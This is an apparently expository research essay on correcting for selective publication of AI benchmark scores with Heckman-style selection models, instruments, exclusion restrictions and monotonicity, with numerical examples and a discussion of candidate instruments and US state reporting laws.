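Both methods can produce estimates without an instrument. The inverse Mills ratio is a curved function of w, so a regression can in principle separate it from a straight-line effect of x even when w and x contain the same variables. In practice, the curve is often nearly straight over the range of the data, so the two are hard to separate.

Toomet and Henningsen simulated 500 observations with a true ρ of −0.7. When a separate variable influenced selection, the estimate of ρ was −0.54 with a standard error of 0.15. When the same variable drove both selection and the outcome, the estimate was −0.13 with a standard error of 0.73, which is compatible with almost any degree of selection. The estimate became precise again when that variable covered a range ten times as wide, because some observations were then almost certain to be selected and needed no correction.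 The equivalent for AI would be a set of evaluations that developers nearly always publish.

Howe found a similar contrast in the simulation where reweighting did badly. With an instrument, the two-step method's 90% intervals covered 88.9% of outcomes even where observations were scarce, and the bias in the predicted mean almost vanished. Without an instrument, its predictions remained badly biased. Maximum likelihood had a further problem because Howe used a neural network for the outcome equation. The network was flexible enough to fit the selection bias as if it were part of the true relationship, and in one trial the estimate of ρ fell to 0.16 when the true value was 0.8. Holding ρ at zero for the first 100 rounds of training solved this, but only with an instrument.

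The normality assumption matters even with an instrument. Toomet and Henningsen tried a related model with strongly skewed errors, and most of the estimated intercepts differed significantly from the true values. Benchmark scores are likely to be skewed near 0% and 100%, where they have little room to move in one direction.

### A record of the unpublished results

Both methods work without the withheld scores, but they require a record that each withheld result exists, along with its values of w. These include the model, the benchmark, who ran the evaluation, and whatever else affects publication. Labour surveys collect the equivalent information by interviewing people without jobs. For AI, the equivalent would be a register of every evaluation that developers ran, with the unpublished scores left blank.

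An analyst can't reliably count the evaluations that developers ran from a public table of scores, because some of the blanks are evaluations that nobody ran. In the two-group example, if developers ran only half of the evaluations that the analyst counts, the publication rates would appear to be 20% and 40% instead of 40% and 80%, and the ratios would become 1.400 and 0.966. Solving the equations would then give ρσ = 6.8 and an estimate of 55.1 for the true mean. That estimate is 4.9 points too low, which is a larger error than that of the uncorrected average, which was 3.2 points too high. If developers run evaluations that never appear in the table even as blanks, the publication rates look too high and the correction is usually too small.

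### From a list of results to a table

The examples so far treat results as a simple list. To estimate capability, an analyst needs a table of models and benchmarks, which requires combining Heckman's equations with the capability curve. Taking the log-odds of each score, ln(score / (1 − score)), turns the curve into a straight line and removes the limits at 0% and 100%, which makes normal errors more plausible. For model m and benchmark b, the equations become

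log-odds of the true score = α_b × (C_m − D_b) + ε_mb

published if γ′w_mb + u_mb > 0

The average log-odds of a published score is then α_b × (C_m − D_b) + ρσ λ(γ′w_mb), where σ is now in log-odds units. Ho and colleagues fitted the curve without the last term.

Capability and selection are harder to separate in a table of scores. If a developer is equally likely to publish any of a model's results, the selection term is the same for all of that model's scores. If the benchmarks also have similar slopes, a higher value of C_m fits the data as well as the selection term does. An instrument that varies only between developers therefore cannot separate the two unless the analyst has other information about how capable the models are. Without that information, the instrument has to make some of a model's results more likely to be published than others.

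The results are also not fully independent, because a developer may make dozens of publication decisions when it prepares a single announcement. The 84 models in the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed came from only 13 providers, so its 2,604 scores reflect far fewer separate reporting policies. Standard errors that treat every cell as an independent decision will be too small.

In a closing exercise, Howe fitted the model to the last public copy of Papers with Code, a site that collected results from machine learning papers, using the eight most often reported datasets for each task. The outcome equation explained a method's score on one dataset using its performance on the others. The selection equation used the same variables, with no instrument, to explain whether the paper reported that score.

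In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate of ρ was exactly 1 or −1. A strict cut-off would also put ρ at 1, but Howe attributes these results to the missing instrument, and the other estimates support that explanation. One comparison between two versions of the ImageNet image-recognition test gave 0.87, while machine translation gave −0.90, which would mean that results were more likely to be reported if they were worse than expected. Another weakness is that performance on other datasets has to be measured from reported scores, which are themselves selected. Howe presents the exercise as a warning about method and does not claim to have measured selection in AI reporting.

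### Averages and single scores

The correction recovers averages better than it recovers any one model's score, because it pools many results to estimate how selective developers are. Suppose two developers each publish 40% of their results and both have a true mean of 60. One picks results at random, so its published average is 60. The other picks with ρ = 0.6, and its published average is 64.6. An analyst who assumes they are equally selective will estimate ρσ at about 2.4 and subtract 2.3 points from each. The mean of the two corrected figures is right, but the figure for the developer that reported honestly is 2.3 points too low and the other is still 2.3 points too high.

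Estimating ρσ separately for each developer would avoid this, but that takes a lot of data. In the two-group example, 200 published results gave an estimate of 4.8 with a standard error of about 1.7. A model release typically comes with far fewer results. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos counted 43 reported benchmark results for Kimi K2.5. With 40 published scores split evenly between the two groups, the standard error would be about 3.9, so an estimate of 4.8 would not be clearly different from zero.

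Predicting a single withheld score is harder still. The average withheld score for results with given traits is

E[y | withheld] = β′x − ρσ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

For group B, this gives an average withheld score of 60 − 4.8 × 1.400 = 53.3. Individual withheld scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 6.8, so a 95% range for any one of them is roughly 40 to 67. More data would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't narrow this range much. Narrowing it requires better information about the particular model, such as its scores on closely related benchmarks.

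The prediction method BenchPress uses that kind of information. It predicts a model's missing scores from its other results, with a median error of 4.6 points. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 6.8 points, but there are more large errors than a normal distribution would produce. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who developed the method, measured its accuracy by hiding published scores and predicting them, which gives little evidence of its accuracy on scores that developers chose to withhold. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026), which fills in similar tables with a model called MatrixFormer, has the same limitation, because the true values of naturally missing scores aren't available to check against.

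The size of the resulting error depends on how selective developers are. In group B, a method that learned only from published scores would predict 61.7 on average. It would pass a test on other published scores, but its predictions for the withheld ones would be 8.4 points too high.

To predict a withheld score properly, an analyst would need to know that the developer had run the evaluation and how selective that developer was, and would need to estimate the model's capability from results already corrected for selection. The prediction would also depend heavily on the normality assumption, because published scores provide little evidence about the shape of the distribution among the worst results. To check the prediction method, someone would have to obtain the withheld scores or rerun the tests, for enough cases to distinguish bias from chance error.

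## What could shift publication without shifting capability?

An instrument must change the chance that a score is published without affecting the true score. None of the obvious candidates for AI evaluations clearly meets the second requirement, known as the exclusion restriction. Benchmark publication dates are probably the most usable today, while new American reporting laws cover too few ordinary benchmarks to help much. A lottery run by an outside evaluator would be better than either.

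### Why the correction needs an exclusion restriction

The earlier two-group example assumed that both groups had the same true mean. Suppose instead that group A consists of small models and group B of large ones, so the means may differ. The analyst now has two equations and three unknowns: the two means and the strength of selection, ρσ. Any assumed value of ρσ gives a pair of means that fits the data.

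| Assumed ρσ | True mean, small models | True mean, large models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6 | 61.7 |
| 2.4 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| 4.8 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 7.2 | 57.7 | 59.2 |

Every row fits the publication rates and the published averages exactly, yet the small models are 3 points ahead in the first row and 1.5 points behind in the last. The spread of scores within each group could help the analyst choose between the rows, but only if they assume normal errors with the same σ in both groups.

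French and Taber (2010), in *Identification of Models of the Labor Market*, prove the general result. In the notation used here, the average published score for results with traits x is

g(x) + h(p(x))

where g is the true average, p is the publication probability and h is the bias. Without an instrument, p depends only on x. Take any function k that is zero when publication is certain. Adding k(p(x)) to the true average and subtracting it from the bias leaves every published average unchanged. French and Taber, who work with medians, show that the two versions can match on the whole distribution of the data, so a larger sample would not help.

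An instrument z makes it possible to separate g(x) from the effect of selection, because p then depends on both x and z. Among results with the same traits, the published average still changes with z, and that change must come from selection because g(x) does not depend on z.

Without an instrument, Heckman's method can estimate the selection effect only from the slight curve of the inverse Mills ratio. As the publication rate rises from 31% to 50% to 69%, the ratio falls from 1.141 to 0.798 to 0.509. A straight line between the first and last values would give 0.825 at 50%. With ρσ at 4.8, the difference between 0.825 and 0.798 amounts to 0.13 score points.

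Detecting a dip that small at two standard errors would take about 46,000 published scores with the same spread as in the example, roughly ten times as many as Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected. If publication rates ran from 16% to 84%, the dip would be 0.52 points and about 3,000 scores would be enough. But a slight curve in the true relationship between model size and score would produce the same dip, and nobody knows whether that relationship is straight.

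The assumed distribution of the errors can also change a result. French and Taber describe a study of young Australian women that corrected for wages being recorded only for workers. Assuming normal errors, the estimated return to a year of education was about 12% at every level of schooling. Under a more flexible distribution, it was over 15% after ten years of schooling and about 5% after fourteen.

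### Results that developers almost always publish

If an instrument can raise the probability of publication close to 100%, the analyst can avoid most of these assumptions. Where developers publish everything, there is no selection, and the published average equals the true average. Econometricians call this identification at infinity, because in the usual model the instrument would have to be infinitely large to make publication certain.

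In practice, the probability of publication stays below 100%. With ρσ at 4.8 and normal errors, the remaining bias is 0.9 points when developers publish 90% of results, 0.5 points at 95% and 0.1 points at 99%. If the rate never exceeds 80%, a fifth of the results stay unpublished at every value of the instrument. French and Taber point out that the data then contain no information about those results, so the overall median cannot be identified without an assumption about their distribution.

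Results that are almost certain to be published must also resemble the ones the analyst wants to learn about. A developer might publish nearly all the results for its best model, but their average would reveal little about its weaker models. The analyst therefore needs cases where nearly all results are published for a reason unrelated to quality.

Comparing models requires less than estimating their capability levels. If small and large models have the same publication probability, the bias is the same for both and cancels when the analyst subtracts one average from the other. Suppose the true means are 50 and 60 and developers publish 60% of results in each group. The published averages will be 53.1 and 63.1, which are both too high but still differ by the correct 10 points. For this comparison, the instrument only has to provide pairs of groups with matching publication rates.

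This shortcut assumes that developers are equally selective. If the small models' developer chose its 60% at random, its published average would be 50, and the apparent difference would be 13.1 points. French and Taber note that the shortcut fails when the hidden factors depend on the observed traits, which makes cases where publication is nearly certain more important. An analyst who suspects that some AI developers are more selective than others would need such cases from each developer.

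### Howe's tests with and without an instrument

Howe's simulations give an idea of how much an instrument helps. Each one started with 2,000 cases, of which the analyst saw about half. The chance of seeing a case fell from about 95% to 5% as an observed trait rose, and the hidden factor described earlier also influenced selection. Howe ran one version without an instrument and one in which the correction could use a random variable that influenced selection but had no effect on the outcome. The table shows how often intervals meant to cover 90% of outcomes did so among the cases least likely to be seen.

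| Method | With an instrument | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.4% | 28.8% |
| Two-step correction | 88.9% | 40.3% |
| Maximum likelihood | 89.1% | 84.7% |

The uncorrected method also did much worse in the second version, because the hidden factor had more influence on selection once the random variable was gone. Part of the two-step method's drop from 88.9% to 40.3% therefore comes from this stronger selection, not just from the loss of the instrument.

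The maximum likelihood intervals covered 84.7% of outcomes even though the estimates were poor. The predicted mean was off by 0.582, which is more than the standard deviation of the noise (0.5), and the estimated correlation was 0.14 instead of 0.9. Coverage was high because the separately trained networks made different predictions, which widened the intervals. The two-step method's mean was off by 0.778 without the instrument and by 0.002 with it.

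Howe also tested the method on real data about California house prices and wine quality, hiding half the cases by a known rule that included an artificial instrument. Among the cases most likely to be hidden, the two-step method scored 0.051 for houses and 0.138 for wine on a measure of miscalibration where zero is perfect, compared with 0.201 and 0.223 without correction. A model trained on all the cases scored 0.026 and 0.049. The correction therefore works fairly well with real outcomes, but Howe built the instrument to be valid, and an analyst of AI benchmarks cannot assume that theirs is.

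Howe's exercise on Papers with Code had no instrument, which probably explains its erratic estimates. The site's tables also mostly record methods from academic papers, and academics have different reasons for leaving out a result than a company launching a product. All of this evidence comes from a single paper by an independent researcher. The simulations are credible because they match long-established theory, but the Papers with Code fits don't show how selective frontier developers are.

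### What a weak instrument does

A weak instrument barely changes the publication rate. In the original two-group example, the rates were 40% and 80%, and the analyst found ρσ by dividing the difference in published averages by the difference in inverse Mills ratios, which was 0.616. If the rates were 40% and 45%, the difference in the ratios would be only 0.086. Dividing by a smaller number magnifies errors in the averages, so with 100 published results in each group, the standard error of the corrected mean would rise from 1.2 points to 10.5.

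A weak instrument also magnifies the bias from small violations of the exclusion restriction. Suppose the true mean in group A is half a point higher than in group B, for some reason the analyst has missed. The estimate for group B is then 0.3 points too low with the strong instrument and 5.1 points too low with the weak one. The second error is larger than the selection bias the correction was supposed to remove. More data would reduce the standard error but not this bias.

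A weak instrument can also go unnoticed because the normality assumption can produce a plausible estimate without it. French and Taber reproduce estimates of how much Catholic high schools raise college attendance among urban non-white students in the United States. One instrument combined a student's Catholic religion with the distance to the nearest Catholic school. A linear method that depended on the instrument gave an impossible effect of 257 percentage points, with a standard error of 244. A model with normal errors gave a believable 48 points with the same instrument, but it gave 45 points with no instrument, so the estimate was coming from the normality assumption.

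An analyst can easily make the same comparison by refitting the model without the instrument. If the estimate and its standard error hardly change, the instrument is contributing little.

### What a candidate has to do

To help estimate individual models' capability, an instrument has to vary between benchmarks for the same model, as the last section explained. It also has to affect whether developers publish the results they have. An instrument that only affects which tests they run can make selective publication look harmless. Suppose developers run all the tests in one group and a random half in another, and in both groups publish 40% of the results they have, with ρσ at 4.8. The share of cells with a published score is 40% in the first group and 20% in the second, but the average published score is 64.6 in both, which is 4.6 points too high. An analyst who treats every blank as a withheld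 result will see the same average at both publication rates and wrongly conclude that there is no selection bias.

Published scores alone cannot show whether an instrument is unrelated to true scores, because the withheld scores are missing. Outsiders can check by running the same tests on models that are still available, whether or not the developer published a score, and seeing whether the results differ with the instrument after the capability curve has accounted for the model and the benchmark. With a standard deviation of 8 points, ruling out a half-point difference this way takes about 2,000 results at each of two values of the instrument.

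### A benchmark's publication date

A developer writing a launch announcement has had time to run a year-old benchmark, may not have had time to run a month-old one, and cannot include one that doesn't exist yet. Howe suggests using dataset release dates as an instrument for academic tables. The dates are public, and they differ between benchmarks for the same model.

A benchmark's recent release date is hard to use here because it mostly affects whether the developer ran the test at all, rather than whether it published the result. The date does affect publication if, for example, a developer has a result but readers don't yet expect to see that benchmark in an announcement. Separating the two effects requires the developer's record of when it ran each test.

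Another difficulty is that a benchmark's age at a model's launch is the launch date minus the benchmark's date. An analyst who gives each model its own capability and each benchmark its own difficulty has to include separate model and benchmark terms in the selection equation too, and these terms absorb any linear effect of age. The analyst can then use only nonlinear effects, such as a jump in publication once a benchmark is a few weeks old.

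A benchmark's age can also affect the score directly, because older questions have had longer to leak into training data, which can raise scores. The safest comparison uses benchmarks released after the developer finished collecting training data but before the model's launch. Rerunning those benchmarks on the same models would show whether true scores still vary with age.

### Page limits

Howe's other suggestion is a conference's page limit, which could change how many results a paper reports because a shorter paper has room for fewer tables. This might work for academic papers, but a company can make its blog posts and system cards as long as it likes.

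Even for papers, authors choose where to submit, and those with a stronger method may aim for a more prestigious conference with a different page limit. A conference that changed its own limit between years would give a better comparison, if the mix of submissions stayed the same. If authors can move the extra results to an appendix, the limit will have little effect. Authors short of space may also cut their worst results first. A tighter limit would then change how selective they are as well as how much they publish, whereas Heckman's model assumes a single ρ.

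A researcher could test whether page limits shift publication without shifting capability by comparing papers from the years before and after a limit changed, and rerunning the methods on the datasets the papers omitted. But a page limit applies to the whole paper, so it does little to separate one method's capability from its authors' reporting habits.

### An outside evaluator's capacity

An outside evaluator has a limited budget and staff, so it can test only some models and benchmarks soon after launch. A developer gains little by withholding a score if it knows that an evaluator is about to publish one. A busy evaluator could therefore make the developer less likely to publish, for reasons unrelated to the model.

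But evaluators probably test the most capable models first. They are also busiest when many developers launch at once, and those launches may include unusually strong models. If the evaluator's log recorded every request, the staff and computing budget available at the time, and when each test ran, an analyst could compare the earlier scores of models that had to wait with those of models that did not. If the stronger models had shorter waits, capacity would fail the exclusion restriction.

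A lottery would avoid the problem. A developer could register its completed evaluations and agree in advance to publish any that the evaluator drew at random, so publication would be certain for those drawn. Howe lists deliberate randomness in data collection among the natural instruments for machine learning.

The drawn results would also make much of the correction unnecessary. With 100 drawn results and a standard deviation of 8 points, their plain average would estimate the true mean with a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 points for Heckman's method with 200 published results in the two-group example. Comparing that average with the results developers chose to publish would show how selective they had been. However, developers would have to agree to the scheme, and the most selective ones would have the least reason to do so.

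### A change in a company's reporting template

Many companies reuse the layout of their system cards from one model to the next. Once a company adds a benchmark to its standard table, leaving out a later model's score is more conspicuous and so less likely. If the company removes a benchmark, it stops publishing scores that it would once have included. Such changes affect some benchmarks and not others for the same model, which is an advantage over page limits.

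The risk is that a company changes which benchmarks it reports because of its scores, as Anthropic may be doing with MRCR. OpenAI's decision to drop SWE-bench Verified is a better candidate because it also applied to models that did not yet have scores. An industry body setting a common reporting template for several companies would be better still.

The natural test compares a benchmark that the change affected with unaffected benchmarks in the same system card. Outsiders would rerun all of them on the models from before and after the change. If the newer models had fallen behind only on the dropped benchmark, the company may have dropped it for that reason. A change at one company is a single event, however many scores it affects, so the estimate would need similar changes at many companies.

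### Legal duties to report

A legal duty to publish could be a good instrument, because it can force a company to release results that it would rather withhold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first of three similar state laws, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (text archived in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But for most developers, this report covers only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

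Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Developers may put the summaries in a system card and may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security.

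The law does not require scores on ordinary coding or maths benchmarks. Developers also have a good deal of choice about which tests to base their summaries on. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The checking is still limited. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, developers wrote most of the disclosures themselves and outside audits were voluntary.

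The other two laws, New York's and Illinois's, take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's uses essentially the same thresholds and requires the same kind of report, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to write further rules, which California's law does not give its own agency. Illinois's law covers developers above the same revenue and computing levels, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, and DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that its audit requirement begins in 2028. Congress had not passed an equivalent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills, including one that would require transparency and outside audits, had reached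 the House floor.

An analyst can't simply compare developers that the laws cover with other developers, because models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and companies with more revenue can afford to build better models. The comparison is more convincing close to a threshold, where a model trained with just over 10²⁶ operations should be nearly as capable as one trained with just under that number.

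The computing threshold is useful only among developers with more than $500 million in revenue, because smaller ones do not have to publish results on either side of it, and that leaves few models. Developers may also keep a model just below the threshold to avoid having to publish, and those that do may differ from the rest. To check for this, an analyst would need each model's exact computing total, including later fine-tuning, which the law counts. A cluster of models just below the threshold would be a warning sign, as would a jump at the threshold in scores measured by outsiders.

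Comparing states will not help, because developers release the same models nationwide. The New York and Illinois laws may change little when they take effect for companies that already publish the California report. Audits in Illinois could change more, but they will begin for every covered company at the same time, and models will also have improved by then. The best available comparison is probably between the catastrophic-risk evaluations and the ordinary benchmarks in the same system card, since the laws affect only the former. However, a duty to report some results may change what readers infer when others are missing.

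Lessons from these laws might not apply to ordinary benchmarks either. A high score in maths helps to sell a model, but a high score on a test of help with biological weapons can bring unwelcome scrutiny and a need for costly safeguards. A developer may prefer to withhold low maths scores and high weapons scores, so ρ could be positive for the maths test and negative for the weapons test.

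## What is single crossing, and why does the correction need it?

An instrument that is unrelated to true scores can still give misleading estimates if it leads developers to publish some results they would have withheld and to withhold others they would have published. Heckman's correction therefore requires single crossing in the instrument, meaning that the instrument shifts publication decisions in only one direction. Single crossing in quality is a different condition, in which developers publish every result above some threshold. The general form of the correction doesn't require this second condition, but Heckman's original version assumes something close to it by assuming normal errors.

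### Two conditions with one name

Let G(y) be what a developer gains by publishing a score of y instead of withholding it. Single crossing in quality means that G changes sign once, from negative to positive, as y rises. The condition fails if, for example, the developer would withhold very high scores to avoid scrutiny.

Single crossing in the instrument compares two decisions about the same result. Let s(z) be 1 if a developer would publish a given result when the instrument has the value z, and 0 if not. Outsiders see only one of these decisions, because the instrument takes only one value for each result. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, stated the condition for programmes that people choose whether to join, and called it monotonicity. For publication, it requires that for any two values z and z′, either

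s(z) ≥ s(z′) for every result, or s(z) ≤ s(z′) for every result

Single crossing gets its name from an equivalent description, in which one index crosses one threshold. In *Identifying Effects of Multivalued Treatments*, Lee and Salanié (2018) use "single-crossing models" in this sense and argue that many real decisions don't fit them.

Monotonicity is plausible for the Vietnam draft lottery, which called up men with low numbers first. A man who would have served with a high number would also have served with a low one. Imbens and Angrist contrast this with a case in which two officials screen applicants. Because the officials weigh the criteria differently, the one who admits more people overall may still reject some applicants whom the other would have accepted.

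*Relaxing monotonicity in endogenous selection models and application to surveys* (Gautier, 2020) gives a similar example with missing data, in which two interviewers ask people about their income. Mrs B gets more answers than Mr A, but a few people answer only Mr A, perhaps because they find out that they went to the same school as him. The choice of interviewer doesn't affect anyone's income, so the exclusion restriction holds while monotonicity fails. An AI company could have the same problem if different employees approve its system cards. The employee who cuts more results overall might still keep a poor maths score that the other would have removed.

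### From one-way responses to a threshold

Suppose that, among results with the same observed traits, the instrument is independent of the true scores and of the decisions s(z). Vytlacil (2002), in *Independence, Monotonicity, and Latent Index Models*, proved that monotonicity then holds if and only if publication follows a threshold rule. In the form that Kline and Walters (2017), in *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence*, use, the rule is

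s(z) = 1 if p(z) ≥ U, and s(z) = 0 otherwise

where p(z) is the publication probability. U measures how reluctant the developer is to publish that result. It is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and it is independent of z.

One half of the equivalence is easy to see. If publication follows this rule, raising p(z) can only add results to the published set.

For the other half, we can use the earlier two-group example, where developers publish 40% of results in one group and 80% in the other. Under monotonicity, the 40% of results that they would publish in the first group are among the 80% that they would publish in the second. We can give those results values of U between 0 and 0.4. The next 40%, which developers would publish only in the second group, get values between 0.4 and 0.8, and the rest get values above 0.8. The threshold rule then reproduces every decision. With more values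 of the instrument, the published sets are still nested, so the same construction works.

Heckman's selection equation is a special case of the threshold rule, with U = Φ(−u), so anyone who uses it assumes monotonicity. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) contrasts the threshold rule with a more general one, s = 1 if q(z, η) ≥ 0, where η can be any list of hidden factors. The general rule allows any pattern of decisions, while under the threshold rule the hidden factors cannot change the direction of the instrument's effect.

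### Why the publication probability is enough

Under the threshold rule, the average published score is

E[y | x, z, published] = g(x) + E[ε | x, U ≤ p(x, z)]

The instrument affects the right-hand side only through the publication probability. If two values of the instrument give the same probability, developers publish the same results under both, so the bias is the same. *Conditioning on the Probability of Selection to Control Selection Bias* (Angrist, 1995) had already shown, without assuming a threshold rule, that holding the publication probability fixed controls the bias under monotonicity.

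Writing the bias as h(p), as in the previous section, also requires the relationship between ε and U to be the same for all traits x. Huber and Melly (2014), in *A test of the conditional independence assumption in sample selection models*, point out that most selection models assume that traits and errors are independent once the selection probability is fixed. Their test checks whether a trait shifts high, middling and low scores by the same amount, as it should under this assumption. If greater model size raised only the top scores, the assumption would be wrong.

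Monotonicity also lets an analyst estimate the average score of the results that the instrument brought in. In the two-group example, the published averages were 64.64 at the 40% rate and 61.68 at the 80% rate. The extra 40% of results therefore average

(0.8 × 61.68 − 0.4 × 64.64) / 0.4 = 58.7

This calculation doesn't use the normality assumption. Gautier gives the continuous version, which tracks how published scores change as the publication probability rises. To get the true mean, the analyst still needs the average of the remaining 20%, which developers don't publish at either rate. Assuming normality, that average is 53.3, which makes the overall mean 60.

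### Thresholds that move in opposite directions

Single crossing can hold in quality but not in the instrument. Suppose two developers each publish every result above a cut-off, and the instrument is an outside evaluator's spare capacity. When the evaluator has more capacity, the first developer lowers its cut-off because the evaluator would reveal its weaker scores anyway, while the second raises its cut-off because it is happy to let the evaluator publish its ordinary results.

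The table assumes that both developers have the same number of results, with a true mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8.

| Evaluator's capacity | First developer publishes | Second developer publishes | Overall rate | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 80% | 60% | 64.4 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 66.4 |
| High | 70% | 30% | 50% | 65.6 |

The last two rows have the same overall publication rate, but the bias is 6.4 points in one and 5.6 in the other, so the publication probability no longer determines the bias. An analyst who applied the two-step method to the first two rows would estimate the true mean at 56.3, 3.7 points too low. If both developers had published 60% of their results at low capacity, the average in the first row would have been 65.2 and the estimate would have equalled the true mean of 60.

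You can't detect the problem from the rates and averages in the first two rows, because a model with monotonicity fits them perfectly. Kline and Walters show this for programme evaluation, using a model in which an instrument draws some people into a programme and pushes others out. This model fits the same participation rates and average outcomes as the standard model but gives a different estimate of the programme's effect.

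In this example, the analyst could solve the problem by analyzing each developer's results separately, because monotonicity has to hold only among results with the same observed traits. That takes more data, and it doesn't help if the direction depends on something the analyst can't observe, such as which customers a developer wants to attract with a particular model.

Merging the evaluation and publication gates can also break monotonicity. Lee and Salanié discuss a "double hurdle", where a case must pass two thresholds. If an instrument makes one threshold easier to pass and the other harder, some cases enter the sample and others drop out. A benchmark's age could have this effect on a table of published scores, because developers are more likely to have run an older benchmark but may be less inclined to feature it in an announcement. Economists are still developing corrections for several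 stages of selection, as in *Identification and Estimation of Semiparametric Multilayered Sample Selection Models* (2026).

### Publishing only middling results

A threshold rule can also describe publication when single crossing fails. Suppose a developer publishes only scores between 60 and 68, because lower ones look bad and higher ones attract unwanted attention. The gain from publishing crosses zero twice, at 60 and at 68. If the instrument widens the band to 56–72, the developer publishes everything it would have published before, plus some other results. The response is therefore monotone, and a threshold rule describes it if U is the score's distance from 64, the middle of both bands.

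Whether monotonicity holds depends on how the band changes. If the whole band moved up to 64–72, the developer would add some high scores and drop some low ones, so monotonicity would fail.

Heckman's correction gives the wrong answer for the widening band, even though the band satisfies monotonicity. With a true mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 8, the published average is 63.7 for the narrow band and 62.9 for the wide one. The two-step method would estimate the true mean at 61.8, which is closer than either published average but still 1.8 points too high, however much data the analyst has.

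The error comes from the normality assumption. If ε and u are jointly normal and ρ is positive, the chance of publication always rises with the score. This is a probabilistic version of single crossing in quality, and it rules out a developer that publishes middling results but withholds its best ones. A correction that left the shape of h(p) open could fit this band of published scores, provided the instrument sometimes widened the band enough to include nearly every result.

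### What each estimator assumes

Kline and Walters compare three versions of the correction that differ in how the average score changes with U. Heckman's uses the normal curve, Olsen's uses a straight line, and a third uses the logistic curve. All three must match the average score of the results that developers publish at both rates and the average score of those that the instrument brings in, so they differ only in their assumptions about the remaining results.

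The next table shows all three applied to the two-group example and to a version with much lower publication rates. The errors really are normal, and the true mean is 60.

| Assumed shape | Estimate with rates of 40% and 80% | Estimate with rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Logistic | 59.9 | 61.0 |
| Straight line | 60.2 | 53.1 |

The choice barely matters when developers publish 80% of results at the higher rate. When they publish 20%, the estimates differ by up to 8 points, and the data provide no basis for choosing among them.

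Semiparametric methods estimate the shape from the data instead. Huber and Mellace review the main ones in *Testing exclusion restrictions and additive separability in sample selection models*. Some drop normality but still combine the traits that affect publication into a single weighted sum. Others also let the publication probability depend on those traits in any way, and the most flexible do the same for the outcome equation. All of these methods keep the threshold rule, so they still require monotonicity.

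Because the methods don't assume a shape, they can estimate the overall level of the models' scores only if some results are almost certain to be published. They can still estimate differences between models, which may be enough for a capability index, where the zero point is arbitrary. In the capability curve, a constant error in the log-odds of every score would make the benchmarks look easier or harder without changing the models' ranking. The error would matter to a buyer who needs to know whether a model can do 60% of a set of tasks or 50%.

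Many of these methods also require the analyst to choose how closely the curve should follow the data, and the results can be sensitive to that choice. Liu and Yu (2019), in *Sample Selection Models with Monotone Control Functions*, avoid this by assuming that the bias moves in only one direction as the publication probability rises. They prove that this follows from a condition called right tail increasing, which requires that

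P(ε > s | u > t) rises with t, for every s

The condition is that the keener a developer is to publish a result, the more likely the result is to exceed any given level. Normal errors with a positive ρ satisfy it, as do many other distributions. The method then fits the bias as a line that falls in steps, and the data determine where the steps occur. The method also tests for selection, because without selection the line would be flat.

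The analyst has to choose the direction in advance, so maths tests and weapons-related tests, where developers may have opposite preferences, need separate fits.

Liu and Yu's assumption is stronger than monotonicity in the instrument. Suppose the band of published scores grows from 60–68 to 52–68 and then to 52–84. Each band contains the one before, so the response is monotone. But the bias falls from 3.7 points to zero and then rises to 2.3, while the assumption only allows it to fall.

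*Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) and *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) present methods that don't need an instrument. They rely instead on a nonlinear relationship between the observed traits and the publication probability. For example, developers might publish most often for mid-sized models, while the log-odds of the true score rise linearly with size. Selection would then explain any bend in the published scores. These methods don't assume normality, but they still assume the threshold rule. Nobody has established that the relationship between size and scores is close enough to linear to use them.

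Other methods don't assume monotonicity. Gautier lets the instrument's effect vary in size and direction across cases. Lee and Salanié allow several thresholds, each with its own hidden factor, but their method needs enough continuous instruments to shift those thresholds. AI evaluations have so few plausible instruments that this requirement is hard to meet.

*Quantile Selection in the Gender Pay Gap* (2025) takes a different approach, which may suit AI developers better because they know the score when they decide. The chance of publication, p(y, x), depends directly on the score and can rise or fall with it. The instrument w has to predict the score without affecting publication once the score is known. The method looks for a function p that satisfies

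E[ s / p(y, x) | w, x ] = 1

This means the published results, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of publication, must add up to the total number of results, published and unpublished, at every value of w. A model's score on a similar test run by an outsider could serve as w, but not if developers also considered that score when deciding what to publish. The method also requires every score to have some chance of publication, so it cannot handle a developer that never publishes scores below a cut-off.

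### Testing exclusion and monotonicity together

Imbens and Angrist called monotonicity fundamentally untestable, because nobody sees both decisions about the same result. However, Huber and Mellace found that monotonicity and the exclusion restriction together have testable consequences.

Suppose switching the instrument from one value to the other raises the publication rate from 40% to 80%. If both assumptions hold, developers would publish the results seen at the lower rate under either value. Such results must make up half of those published at the higher rate, since 40 / 80 = 0.5. The analyst doesn't know which half, but its average score must lie between the average of the lowest-scoring half and the average of the highest-scoring half.

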